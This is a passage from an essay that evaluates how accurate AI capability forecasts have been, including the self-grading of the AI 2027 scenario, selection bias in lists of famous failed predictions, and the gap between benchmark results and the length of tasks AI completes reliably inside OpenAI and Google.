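Todd judges that, overall, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. He suggests that reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. This rule is loose, because it lets events take up to three times as long as forecast. Under the same rule, Anthropic's March 2025 forecast would mean that powerful AI arrives between early 2027 and about the end of 2030. Nobody knows whether a rule drawn from short forecasts works for longer ones, but even the end of 2030 is more than a decade before the AI Impacts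 date of 2042.

Several larger predictions can be checked soon. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction at Davos that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". It also quotes Sam Altman as saying that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029.

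### AI 2027

In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, graded its own AI 2027 scenario. For each measurable prediction, it estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. At that rate, progress the scenario expects in a year would take about 18 months.

The results varied considerably by topic:

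- The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best real score was 74.5%, so AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company in the scenario.
- AI sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the group now thinks it had overestimated the effect in early 2025.

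The overall figure depends on how the group combines these results. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. It also found an error in a graph of time horizons that it had published with the scenario. Real progress was 66% as fast as the faulty graph showed, but 104% as fast as the underlying model had projected. The group was grading its own work and could have reported only the more flattering comparison, so it deserves some credit for publishing both and for using the lower overall figure.

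Progress has since come closer to the scenario. Todd, citing a later update by the group, puts it at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts available. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, a year later than the scenario, so he already expected events to happen somewhat later than it described.

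This record weakens the claim that accurate forecasts require inside information. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a year before the scenario came out, and his small non-profit had no access to frontier companies' unreleased models. His experience at OpenAI may still have helped, but Todd and most of the AI Digest forecasters also came reasonably close on some measures by extending public trends.

### Which forecasts to count

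AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five with known outcomes by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four that failed were Amodei's forecast about code, Musk's about 2025, Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

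These five forecasts are weak evidence against AI's optimists, because people remember a forecast partly for being extreme, and extreme forecasts usually fail. Even if the five were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. A list of famous claims that AI would never do something, with the dates when it did, would make the sceptics look just as bad.

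Marking forecasts only as hits or misses also fails to show how close they came. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as false. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, AI solved one about nine months after his deadline. The median academic expected this to happen 28 years later than that, but that forecast is not on any list of failed predictions.

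A fairer record would include every dated claim a person made over a fixed period chosen before the outcomes were known, and measure how far off each one was. It would also check the ranges people give. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On one question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right. He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who did not.

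### Benchmarks and real work

Early forecasts have succeeded mostly on benchmarks, and a high score on a benchmark is not the same as human-level AI. An older review published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated several other measures, including computing power. Its author doubted that all of these measures were relevant, since one tracked supercomputers used mostly for other work.

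The companies' own data are a better reason for caution. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff gave to AI. At 80% reliability, AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

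Some of this gap arises because METR measures a task by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for a tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. Exponential growth could also close even a hundredfold gap in about two years, since that is about seven doublings at one every three and a half months. But Naam finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026, so the gap was widening.

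Whether a forecast looks too cautious or too optimistic can depend on the measure. The Institute's experts predicted 3.4 hours on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026, which was too cautious. As a forecast of the work AI could do reliably inside OpenAI, the same number would have been about 13 times too high.

Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks people who said AI would improve very fast have clearly been right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. AI revenue, which almost everyone underestimated, is a partial answer, since customers pay for work they find useful. But Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and on those measures the cautious forecasts have held up.
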